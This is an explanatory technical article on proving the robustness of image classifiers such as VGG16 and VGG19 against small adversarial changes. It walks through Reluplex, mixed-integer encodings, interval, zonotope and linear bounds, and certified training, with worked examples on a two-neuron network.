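# Robustness verification of image classifiers such as VGG16 and VGG19, and what the proofs guarantee

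## The networks and the property to be proved

Robustness verification is a branch of formal methods, the field of computer science in which people prove that a program behaves as intended instead of only testing it. Here the programs are image classifiers, neural networks that take a photograph and name the object in it. A classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after a change too small for anyone to notice. A robustness proof rules this out for a single photograph by showing that the classifier gives the same label to every image within a stated distance of it. Such proofs are manageable for small networks but hard for large ones, and researchers have often used VGG16 and VGG19, two large networks from 2014, to test how well their methods scale.

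### From a photograph to a thousand scores

VGG16 takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. In an ordinary eight-bit image, each is a whole number from 0 to 255. The output is 1,000 scores, one for each class in the version of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) used to train the network. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

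Stanford University's *Convolutional Neural Networks* teaches students that each layer turns one block of numbers into another. VGG16 uses only four kinds of operation to do this. A convolution slides a 3 by 3 filter across the block, and at each position it multiplies the values under the filter by learned weights and adds them up. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 new values at every position. A ReLU, the function max(0, z), then replaces each negative result with zero. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each 2 by 2 square, which halves the block's height and width. In the fully connected layers at the end, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs.

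*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) gives the layer sizes used in the table. Max pooling follows each of the five groups of convolutions.

| Kind of layer | Output of each layer | Layers in VGG16 | Layers in VGG19 | ReLUs in VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 64 filters | 224 × 224 × 64 | 2 | 2 | 6,422,528 |
| Convolution, 128 filters | 112 × 112 × 128 | 2 | 2 | 3,211,264 |
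| Convolution, 256 filters | 56 × 56 × 256 | 3 | 4 | 2,408,448 |
| Convolution, 512 filters | 28 × 28 × 512 | 3 | 4 | 1,204,224 |
| Convolution, 512 filters | 14 × 14 × 512 | 3 | 4 | 301,056 |
| Fully connected | 4,096 | 2 | 2 | 8,192 |
| Fully connected, final scores | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Total | | 16 | 19 | 13,555,712 |

Hugging Face's *Model card for vgg16.tv_in1k* lists 13.6 million activations for the network, which agrees with the sum. VGG19's three extra layers bring its total to about 14.9 million ReLUs.

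The number of parameters in VGG16, 138 million learned weights and constants, is a slightly misleading measure of how hard the network is to verify. Chains of multiplications and additions are easy to reason about, however long they are. The ReLUs are harder because each one switches between two rules, and a proof has to deal with every ReLU that could switch somewhere in the set of images it covers. Nearly half of the ReLUs are in the first two convolutions, whereas about 103 million of the parameters are in the first fully connected layer, where each of 4,096 neurons has a weight for each of 25,088 inputs.

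### Why a network from 2014

Simonyan and Zisserman worked in the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, hence the name, and they wanted to know whether depth alone makes a classifier better. They held the rest of the design fixed and trained networks of 11 to 19 layers. Small filters made the depth affordable. Three stacked 3 by 3 convolutions cover the same 7 by 7 patch of the image as one large convolution, with 27 weights for every 49 in the large one, and the signal passes through three rounds of ReLUs instead of one. (The extra rounds helped the classifier and now make life harder for the verifier.)

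Their team came second in the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. Its entry averaged the outputs of seven networks and had a top-5 error of 7.3 percent, meaning that the right class was not among the five highest scores for 7.3 percent of the test images. The winner, GoogLeNet, had a top-5 error of 6.7 percent. Robustness proofs mostly concern the highest-scoring class from a single pass through one network, and accuracy is lower on that measure. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the catalogue of a widely used software library, lists an accuracy of 71.6 percent for VGG16 and 72.4 percent for VGG19.

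VGG16 and VGG19 are long out of date as classifiers. The same catalogue lists EfficientNet-B0 at 77.7 percent accuracy with 5.3 million parameters, about a twenty-sixth of VGG16's, and ResNet-50 at 80.9 percent with 25.6 million. A large vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate, reaches 88.6 percent.

Researchers have kept using VGG16 anyway, for practical reasons. Simonyan and Zisserman released their trained models, so different groups can work on the same network. The architecture is a single chain of the four operations above, so a tool built for small ReLU networks can at least read it. The network is also large. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, chose VGG16 and VGG19 as examples of real-world classifiers with high accuracy on ImageNet. They proved robustness for both on small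 sets of images and knew of only one earlier method that could handle such networks. Five years later, VGG16 was still the largest network by parameter count in the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list it at 138 million parameters. The next largest has 68 million, and the competition's CIFAR-100 classifiers have at most 3.8 million parameters and only 3,072 inputs.

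### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a small change to a correctly classified image can make a network misclassify it. Until then, the common assumption was that a network that does well on new photographs would also be right about slightly altered copies of a photograph it classifies correctly. For each image, they picked a wrong class and searched for the smallest change that would make the network choose that class, while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. Finding the true minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. The search succeeded on every network they studied and every image they tried. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

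One of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested was AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet challenge in 2012. The altered pictures in their paper look like the originals, but AlexNet labelled each of them an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If this is the root-mean-square measure they define for their other experiments, it equals about 1.7 grey levels out of 255.

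Experiments on handwritten digits show why ordinary testing had missed the problem. For a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.065 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, a larger change, caused no errors. At a noise level of 1, a person could hardly read the digits, yet the network still classified half of them correctly. Adversarial images therefore lie close to nearly every correctly classified image, but they are so rare that random sampling does not find them. Other networks also misclassified many of these images, including some networks trained on entirely different images.

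Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples arise because these networks are so linear. A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a network computes a weighted sum of all 150,528 input values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If each input moves by 1/255, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the small effects add up and the sum rises by about 5.9. If the directions are chosen at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the sum typically changes by about 0.015. The weights are invented, but the ratio between the two changes depends only on the number of inputs.

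Researchers then developed defences, and new attacks broke them. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), gives this continuing cycle as the reason to look for proofs, since a defence that has withstood every attack so far may still fail against the next one.

### The property as a formula

Take a photograph $x_0$ whose correct class is $y$, and write $f_j(x)$ for the score that the network gives class $j$ on image $x$. The margin over a rival class $j$ is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. Let $B_\epsilon(x_0)$ be the perturbation set, the images within distance $\epsilon$ of the photograph. The network is locally robust at $x_0$ if

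$$f_y(x) - f_j(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in B_\epsilon(x_0) \text{ and every } j \neq y.$$

For an ImageNet classifier, all 999 margins between the correct class and the other classes must be positive for every image in the perturbation set. If the network misclassifies the original photograph, the property fails, because the photograph belongs to its own perturbation set. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) treats robustness as a case of a more general property, that every input from a set X leads to an output in a set Y. This general form also applies to networks that steer vehicles or predict wear in machine parts.

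Li and colleagues write the same property as a minimisation: for each rival, find the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set and check that it is above zero. The exact minimum is not needed, because a lower bound above zero is enough. If the smallest margin is 2.0, showing that it is at least 0.3 completes the proof, but showing only that it is at least −1.1 leaves open whether the network is robust, even though it is. Most methods for large networks are ways of getting a lower bound that takes little computation and is still above zero.

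### What a distance of epsilon contains

The definition does not specify how to measure distance, and the choice affects which images the set contains. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0 distance is the number of values that changed, regardless of how much. Liu and colleagues note that L-infinity is common because it gives linear constraints. The perturbation set is then a box in which each pixel value varies within its own interval, independently of the others.

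The smallest useful box has epsilon equal to one grey level, or 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. Each of the 150,528 values can go down by one level, stay the same or go up by one, which gives 3 to the power 150,528 different eight-bit images, a number with 71,821 digits. In practice there are slightly fewer, because a value at 0 or 255 can move only one way. If a machine had classified a billion images a second since the Big Bang, its total would have only 27 digits. A proof covers every image in the box, including those with fractional values.

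Yet the box is tiny. It contains the original photograph brightened by one grey level but not by two, and it almost never contains the same photograph shifted one pixel to the left. This is one reason people dispute whether pixel boxes are the right sets to prove properties about.

An epsilon means little unless the distance it refers to is also given, because the same change to an image can be small by one distance and large by another. At a corner of the box, every value differs from the original by one grey level, so the L-infinity distance is 1/255, the L0 distance is the full 150,528, and the L2 distance is √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. If instead a single pixel changes from black to white, the L0 distance is only 3 and the L2 distance is similar to the corner's, at about 1.73, but the L-infinity distance is 1, which is 255 times as large.

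### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verifier takes a network and a perturbation set and returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means that every margin stays positive. "Refuted" should mean that the verifier has found a counterexample, an image in the set that the network misclassifies. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. "Unknown" means that the verifier ran out of time or that its bounds were too loose to decide.

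The word "should" is there because usage varies. Liu and colleagues point out that some programs return "violated" when their estimate of the possible outputs extends outside the allowed region. The property may still hold, because the estimate may be too large. When two tools disagree in VNN-COMP, the organisers accept the claim of a violation only if the tool provides a valid counterexample. A correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

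A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a formal-methods survey, explains that soundness rules out missed violations and completeness rules out false alarms. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines completeness more weakly, requiring only that the verifier recognise every true property as true. Under that definition, a program that answers "proved" to everything is complete.

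Verification that is both sound and complete takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues describe complete verification as NP-complete, so in practice the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network. For a network as large as VGG16, a verifier usually either gives up completeness and can return "unknown", or is complete in theory but reaches the time limit before it finishes.

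### Certified accuracy

Each robustness proof covers a single image. To describe a whole classifier, researchers run the verifier over a test set and report certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust at a stated epsilon. Certified accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, which is 71.6 percent for the VGG16 in PyTorch's catalogue. It describes only the test images, and any new image needs its own proof.

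Attacks give an upper limit on the share of images a network classifies robustly, and sound verifiers give a lower limit. Suppose a network classifies 720 of 1,000 test images correctly. If an attack finds counterexamples for 500 of the 720, at most 220 are robust. If a sound verifier proves that 90 are robust, the true share is between 9 and 22 percent of the test set, and the remaining 130 of those 220 are undecided. Li and colleagues likewise describe attack and verification as an over-estimate and an under-estimate of the same quantity. A paper that reports only failed attacks therefore gives an upper limit on robustness, not a guaranteed minimum.

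One of the VNN-COMP benchmarks consists almost entirely of such open cases. It uses two small vision transformers and images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs with 3,072 values each, at an epsilon of 1/255. Its proposers removed the images that a simple proof method could already handle and those for which a strong attack, with 1,000 separate starts of 100 steps each, found a counterexample. They kept 100 of the remaining images per network. The attack made up to 100,000 failed attempts on each of these, but the number of images in the box around each one has 1,466 digits.

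## From exact solving to bounding the outputs, 2014 to 2019

Some researchers tried to prove robustness by computing the smallest margin in the perturbation set exactly. This worked for networks with a few hundred ReLUs and, under favourable conditions, for some with about a hundred thousand. Others sought only a lower bound on this margin, which takes much less computation.

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show both approaches. Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

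$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{margin} = 3.5 - h_1 - h_2.$$

The inputs fill a square, the L-infinity perturbation set of radius 1 around (0, 0). Each ReLU is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, giving zero. That makes four cases, and the margin is linear in each. With both ReLUs active, the margin is $3.5 - 2x_1$, which is at least 1.5. With only the first active, it is $3.5 - x_1 - x_2$, which is also at least 1.5, and by symmetry the same bound holds with only the second active. With neither active, it is 3.5. The smallest margin is therefore 1.5, so the network is robust on the square.

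The trouble is the number of cases, which doubles with every unstable ReLU.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to avoid most of the cases. They started from the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex gives every variable a value, finds a variable that is outside its permitted range, and repairs it by adjusting others. It continues until every variable is in range or it can show that no assignment will achieve this. Reluplex extends simplex by representing each ReLU with two variables, one for the input and one for the output, and temporarily allowing the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the input variable. It repairs a mismatched pair much as simplex repairs an out-of-range variable. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only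 when the same pair has needed five repairs.

Reluplex also tightens the ranges of the variables as it runs, and for the two-neuron network this rules out a counterexample without any splits. A counterexample would need a margin of zero or less, so $h_1 + h_2$ would have to be at least 3.5. Neither output can exceed 2, so each would have to be at least 1.5. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so both would be active and their sum would be $2x_1$. That would require $x_1$ to be at least 1.75, but $x_1$ cannot exceed 1. On real networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, the tightened ranges fixed all the others.

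The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which its developers had explored replacing with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

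Katz and colleagues proved that the advice from 42 of the networks is never "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. For 41 networks, they also proved a limit on the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, but they ran out of time on four more. Those 41 proofs took 394,517 seconds, or about four and a half days, and 1.5 million splits. They also found a counterexample to one property, an input on which a network's output contradicted the lookup table.

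General-purpose tools did far worse than Reluplex. On eight simpler problems, with a four-hour limit on each, two of four well-known logic solvers solved none and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

Katz and colleagues also proved local robustness around a few chosen inputs, and the time needed rose quickly with the radius. For the slowest input, the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, a little over four hours, at radius 0.1. The network took five input values, whereas VGG16 takes 150,528.

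### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Whether a counterexample exists is a question of this kind. One half of the proof is easy, because running the network once is enough to check a proposed input. For the other half, they encoded a logic puzzle as a network.

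The puzzle, 3-SAT, consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then evaluate a clause with the terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. For "not C", the network first computes 1 minus the input for C. The last layer adds up the results for all $n$ clauses, so an input solves the puzzle if the total is $n$. A fast method that worked for every network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

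The published proof contains a small error. A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction must force each input close to 0 or 1. For a small number $\delta$, the paper adds the expression $\max(0, \delta - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \delta)$ and requires the result to lie between 0 and $\delta$. But every input meets this condition, including $x = 0.5$, where the result is 0. The theorem still holds, because the proof can instead require $x - \max(0, 2x - 1)$ to be zero, which for $x$ between 0 and 1 happens only at 0 and 1.

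NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a quick proof may still exist for a particular network and photograph. The next method succeeded because of such cases.

### ReLUs as yes-or-no variables

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, handed the problem to an optimiser that accepts linear constraints and variables restricted to whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input $z$ and output $h$, and that $z$ is certain to lie between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. Introduce a variable $a$ that is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive, and require

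$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $a = 0$, the first and third constraints force $h$ to be 0. If $a = 1$, the second and fourth force $h$ to equal $z$. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Max pooling has a similar encoding, with one yes-or-no variable for each input. The verifier can drop any input that is certainly smaller than another.

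A stable ReLU needs no such variable. If $l$ is at least 0, the output is $z$, and if $u$ is at most 0, the output is 0. The size of the search therefore depends on how tight the bounds $l$ and $u$ are. Tjeng and colleagues first computed quick bounds for every ReLU, then computed tighter ones only for ReLUs that still appeared unstable. The values of $l$ and $u$ in the constraints also affect the solving time. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the two separate bounds with a single symmetric one, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds.

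With these savings, their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex at finding the smallest change that fools a digit classifier. It was also the first to determine robustness for every image in a test set of handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network and an epsilon of 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, it found that the network failed on 4.38 percent of the images, including those misclassified without any change, and proved the network robust on the rest. The largest network they tried had 107,496 units and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The search reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31 percent of those images.

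The number of unstable ReLUs explains this better than network size does. One digit classifier had 48,064 ReLUs, but on average only 312 were unstable. Tjeng and colleagues also compared two networks with the same design and 4,804 ReLUs each. The one with 121 unstable ReLUs took 3.5 seconds per image, and the one with 546 took 136 seconds.

If all of VGG16's 13.6 million ReLUs were unstable, the number of cases would have about four million digits. Most would be stable if the input set were small enough, so a fairer guess uses the shares of unstable ReLUs that Tjeng and colleagues measured. VGG16 would have about 88,000 unstable ReLUs at the lowest share, 0.65 percent, and 1.5 million at the 11 percent measured for the slower network in the pair. These figures are only a rough indication, because the digit experiments used a different epsilon. Even the lower one is nearly 300 times the number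 of ReLUs in an aircraft network, and Reluplex failed on some of those networks. Each step of the search would also have to solve a linear program with millions of variables. Splitting alone will not solve a problem of that size, although it became useful again when later verifiers combined it with good bounds.

### Two early attempts on VGG16

Some researchers tried to verify VGG16 anyway, and avoided reasoning about its ReLUs by running the network on a large but finite set of changed inputs. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues searched layer by layer. They chose a set of values inside the network, moved them up and down in fixed steps, and checked whether the final class changed. If it did not, they continued the search in the next layer with a refined set of steps.

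They published results for two street signs on VGG16, working with the 3,211,264 values in its second layer. Changing 6,346 of these values changed one sign's class to "bird house". They reported the other sign as "safe" after finding no misclassification while working with 20,000 values, or 0.6 percent of the layer.

The method guarantees much less than it seems to. The search is proven to find every misclassification in the region if its steps are "minimal", meaning that the class cannot change and change back within a single step. Huang and colleagues say that computing minimal steps is impractical, and that for a large network even checking whether given steps are minimal is generally intractable. In their smallest experiment, on a network with two inputs, they tested nine points on a grid around one input. All nine had the same class, but other points in the region did not. The search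 missed this until it moved to the first hidden layer.

Katz and colleagues objected at the time that checking a finite set of points proves nothing about the points in between. Huang and colleagues answered that digital images are themselves discrete. This answer works for steps of one grey level in the pixels, but not for coarser steps or for values in a hidden layer, which are not grey levels. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the method with a guarantee of finding any misclassification and with handling networks such as VGG16. Each claim has a basis, but the VGG16 result did not come with the guarantee. That result also has no epsilon, because the method changed values in the second layer rather than pixels.

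Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, worked on the pixels themselves and used L0 distance. They asked how many input values an adversary must change to flip the network's answer, if each can take any legal value. Their method first changes one value at a time, trying a grid of settings for each. It records how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls and checks whether the worst case changes the answer. If it does not, changing any single value is safe, and the method goes on to all pairs, then all triples. It also combines the most damaging changes until the answer flips, which gives an upper limit on the number of changes needed.

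The number of network runs needed grows very fast with the number of inputs changed at once. VGG16 has 150,528 inputs, which form 11.3 billion pairs. With four settings per input, as in the experiments on digits, the pairs alone would need 181 billion runs. Ruan and colleagues therefore tested only single changes for VGG16 and VGG19, on one image. They report a "local robustness" of 15 for VGG16, but this is the midpoint between a lower limit of 1 and an implied upper limit of 29. The guarantee is only that changing any one value leaves the answer the same.

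Even that guarantee is limited in two ways. First, the confidence could fall further between grid points than at the points themselves. A theorem in the paper bounds this extra fall using how steeply the network's output can change, but the check tests only the class at the grid points and does not account for the extra fall. Second, the check tests only the change that lowers the confidence most. Suppose one change lowers it from 0.90 to 0.40 and spreads the difference over hundreds of classes, so that the correct class still wins, while another lowers it only to 0.45 but raises a single rival to 0.50. The second change causes an error that the check would miss.

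For a set this small, brute force would have been more convincing. An eight-bit image has 150,528 × 255 = 38,384,640 variants that differ from it in exactly one value. A machine that classifies 1,000 images a second could try them all in under eleven hours, and the result would be unconditional. But nobody can enumerate the images in the L-infinity box of one grey level, so a proof for such a box has to reason about whole sets of images.

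### Intervals

The simplest way to do so is to replace every number in the network with a range. Suppose each input $x_j$ to a layer lies within $r_j$ of a central value $c_j$. A neuron that computes $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j + b_i$ then satisfies

$$z_i \;\in\; \sum_j W_{ij}\, c_j + b_i \;\pm\; \sum_j |W_{ij}|\, r_j .$$

A ReLU turns the range from $l$ to $u$ into the range from $\max(0, l)$ to $\max(0, u)$. Repeating these two rules layer by layer gives a range for every score or margin. The result is an over-approximation, which contains everything the network can produce and perhaps more. The proof succeeds if the lower end of every margin's range is positive.

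In the two-neuron network, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ both lie between −2 and 2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ both lie between 0 and 2. The margin is therefore at least $3.5 - 2 - 2 = -0.5$. The network is robust, but interval bounds cannot prove it because this lower bound is negative.

The neuron $h_1$ is 2 only when both inputs are 1, and $h_2$ is 2 only when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is −1. These cannot happen together, but the intervals do not record that both neurons depend on the same $x_2$.

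### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of it. The verifier writes every quantity in the network as a linear expression in a shared list of variables, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1. In the example, the first two variables are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Adding linear expressions or multiplying them by weights gives linear expressions, so convolutions and fully connected layers cause no error. A stable ReLU causes none either.

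An unstable ReLU is not linear, so the verifier has to enclose it in something that is. DeepZ, a verifier from 2018, encloses it between two parallel lines with slope $u/(u-l)$. One passes through the origin and the other touches the ReLU at both ends of its range. The output becomes

$$h = \lambda z + \mu + \mu e, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-u\,l}{2(u - l)},$$

where $e$ is a new variable between −1 and 1 that covers the space between the lines. As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, each unstable ReLU adds one such variable.

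With $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, both $\lambda$ and $\mu$ equal 0.5. So

$$h_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} e_1, \qquad h_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} e_2 .$$

The two $x_2$ terms cancel in the sum, which intervals do not capture. The margin is $2.5 - x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e_2$, and its smallest value is 0.5, so the network is proved robust. The zonotope's upper bound is looser than the interval one, at 4.5 instead of the correct 3.5, because the parallel lines allow $h_1$ and $h_2$ to be negative.

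The price is memory. A perturbation set that lets every pixel value of a VGG16 input vary starts with 150,528 variables. After the first convolution, each of 3,211,264 values is an expression in those variables. Stored in full at four bytes per coefficient, the expressions would take up 1.9 terabytes, before a single ReLU had added to the list. Early expressions are mostly zeros, since a 3 by 3 filter looks at only a few pixels, but they fill up in later layers. (ImageStars, the sets behind the 2020 proofs for VGG16 and VGG19, also describe images by linear expressions in shared variables.)

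Zonotopes can also supply bounds to an exact solver. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes RefineZono, which first tries a zonotope and, if the result is "unknown", passes the bounds it has found to a mixed-integer program. On a digit classifier with 150 neurons, this was faster than Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. For VGG16, the mixed-integer step would have the same scaling problem as earlier exact methods.

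### The triangle and linear bounds

The mixed-integer encoding leads to a tighter enclosure of the ReLU almost by accident. Let $a$ take any value between 0 and 1 instead of only the two ends. The two upper limits on $h$ are then $u\,a$, which rises with $a$, and $z - l(1-a)$, which falls. The largest $h$ they permit together is where they meet, at $a = (z-l)/(u-l)$, and this leaves

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

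On a graph of $h$ against $z$, these three lines form a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU between $l$ and $u$. The variables no longer have to be whole numbers, so a linear program can find the smallest margin that the triangles allow.

In the example, the upper edge is $h \le z/2 + 1$, and the linear program gives 0.5, the same as the zonotope. One point that reaches this value is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$. There the triangles allow $h_1 = h_2 = 1.5$, while the network gives 1 for both.

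The triangle is the best enclosure when only the range of $z$ is known. Here $z$ is a sum of inputs whose ranges are also known, and Tjeng and colleagues point out that extra constraints can then help. In this network, two such constraints close the gap completely. Since $x_1$ is at most 1, $h_1$ is at most $1 + x_2$ and $h_2$ is at most $1 - x_2$. Adding these bounds cancels $x_2$, so $h_1 + h_2$ is at most 2 and the margin is at least 1.5, which is the exact answer. The difficulty in a large network is finding useful constraints of this kind among the enormous number available.

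Solving a linear program over all the triangles of a large network is still slow. CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues in 2018, and DeepPoly, from 2019, avoid this by keeping only two lines for each unstable ReLU. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line gives the bound $h \ge \alpha z$ for some slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A common rule sets $\alpha = 1$ if $u$ is larger than $-l$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise, which leaves the smaller area between the lines.

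The verifier then works backwards from the margin. Wherever the margin contains a ReLU output with a negative coefficient, it substitutes the upper line, and wherever the coefficient is positive, the lower line. Each substitution can only make the expression smaller, so the result remains a valid lower bound. Next it writes each $z$ in terms of the previous layer and repeats the procedure until only the inputs are left. For the example this takes two steps:

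$$3.5 - h_1 - h_2 \;\ge\; 3.5 - \left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1\right) - \left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1\right) = 1.5 - x_1 \;\ge\; 0.5.$$

In general the last line has the form $d + g \cdot x$, where $d$ is a constant and $g$ has one coefficient for each input. Its minimum over a box of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$ is $d + g \cdot x_0 - \epsilon \sum_j |g_j|$, which can be computed without a search. If this minimum is positive for every rival class, the proof is complete. The proof uses only additions and multiplications, which suit graphics processors well.

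Linear bounds still take more computation than intervals. The lines for each ReLU depend on $l$ and $u$, so the verifier has to bound the neurons in every hidden layer before it can bound the margin. The most accurate way to bound them is to run a backward pass for each neuron. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that DeepPoly was 8.1 times slower than DeepZ and 9.5 times slower than intervals in one set of experiments on handwritten digits.

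### What depth and radius do to the bounds

If the inputs of the two-neuron network range from $-r$ to $r$ instead of from −1 to 1, the same calculations give the bounds in the table.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | At r = 1 | Proof succeeds for r below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 3.5 − 4r | −0.5 | 0.875 |
| Zonotope, triangle or linear bounds | 3.5 − 3r | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| Exact minimum | 3.5 − 2r | 1.5 | 1.75 |

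The gap between the linear bound and the true value equals $r$, so it grows in proportion to the radius. In a larger network it grows faster, because each triangle gets taller and more ReLUs become unstable. The triangle's height above the ReLU at $z = 0$ is $-u\,l/(u-l)$, which increases as the range widens. If a neuron's input is 0.3 for the original photograph, its ReLU is stable and contributes no error as long as the perturbation moves that input by less than 0.3.

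Depth also loosens interval bounds, for a different reason. For example, if one layer computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and the next computes half the sum and half the difference of those results, the pair returns $x_1$ and $x_2$ unchanged but doubles the width of their intervals. Eight such pairs make 16 layers, the depth of VGG16, and leave the intervals 256 times too wide. Zonotopes and linear bounds are exact here because the layers contain no ReLUs.

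With ReLUs in the way, they have the same trouble in a milder form. Add one neuron to the example, $g = \max(0,\, h_1 + h_2 - 2)$, and subtract it from the margin. Since $h_1 + h_2$ never exceeds 2, this neuron always gives zero and the smallest margin is still 1.5. But the linear bounds on $h_1$ and $h_2$ allow their sum to reach 3. As far as the verifier can tell, the input to the new neuron ranges from −2 to 1, so it treats the ReLU as unstable and gives it the upper line $g \le (h_1 + h_2)/3$. Then

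$$3.5 - h_1 - h_2 - g \;\ge\; 3.5 - \tfrac{4}{3}(h_1 + h_2) \;\ge\; 3.5 - \tfrac{4}{3} \times 3 = -0.5 .$$

The verifier returns "unknown" instead of "proved" because its bounds are too loose on a neuron that has no effect on the output. Errors in one layer also widen the ranges computed for the next. Wider ranges mean more unstable ReLUs and taller triangles, which cause even larger errors.

Tjeng and colleagues used an exact solver to find the smallest L-infinity change that would fool each of their small digit classifiers, and compared it with the largest radius that several bounding methods could prove safe. The best method's radius was less than half the size of that change, and the gap was wider for deeper networks.

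### Training networks that are easy to verify

If the bounds are too loose for a network, one remedy is certified training, which adjusts the weights to make the lower bounds on the margins large for the training images. Ordinary training tries to enlarge only the margins themselves. Interval bound propagation performs certified training with the interval rules above, which are fast enough to apply at every training step. Training commonly starts with a radius near zero and increases it gradually, because a new network's intervals are otherwise so wide that they provide little guidance for adjusting the weights.

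Training can use even the loosest bounds available, because the weights can change until the bounds are no longer loose. For example, a network with the margin $3.5 - 2\max(0, x_1)$ has the same smallest value on the square as before, 1.5, and intervals find it exactly because $x_1$ appears only once and nothing has to cancel. But at the point (0, 1) the old margin is 2.5 and the new one is 3.5, since the new network ignores $x_2$. If $x_2$ carried information about the right class, the new network has lost it. Training for tight bounds tends to reduce accuracy in this way, and *RNN-Guard* (2023), which applies zonotopes to networks for sequences, notes the same loss for certified training generally.

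Other bounds can replace intervals. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) combines intervals with a form of zonotope and claims provable robustness for networks ten times as large as those in earlier work. The networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified most easily were trained with bounds based on the triangle relaxation. Of the two networks with 4,804 ReLUs each, the one with certified training had 121 unstable ReLUs, while the one with adversarial training, which uses attacked images and never computes a bound, had 546.

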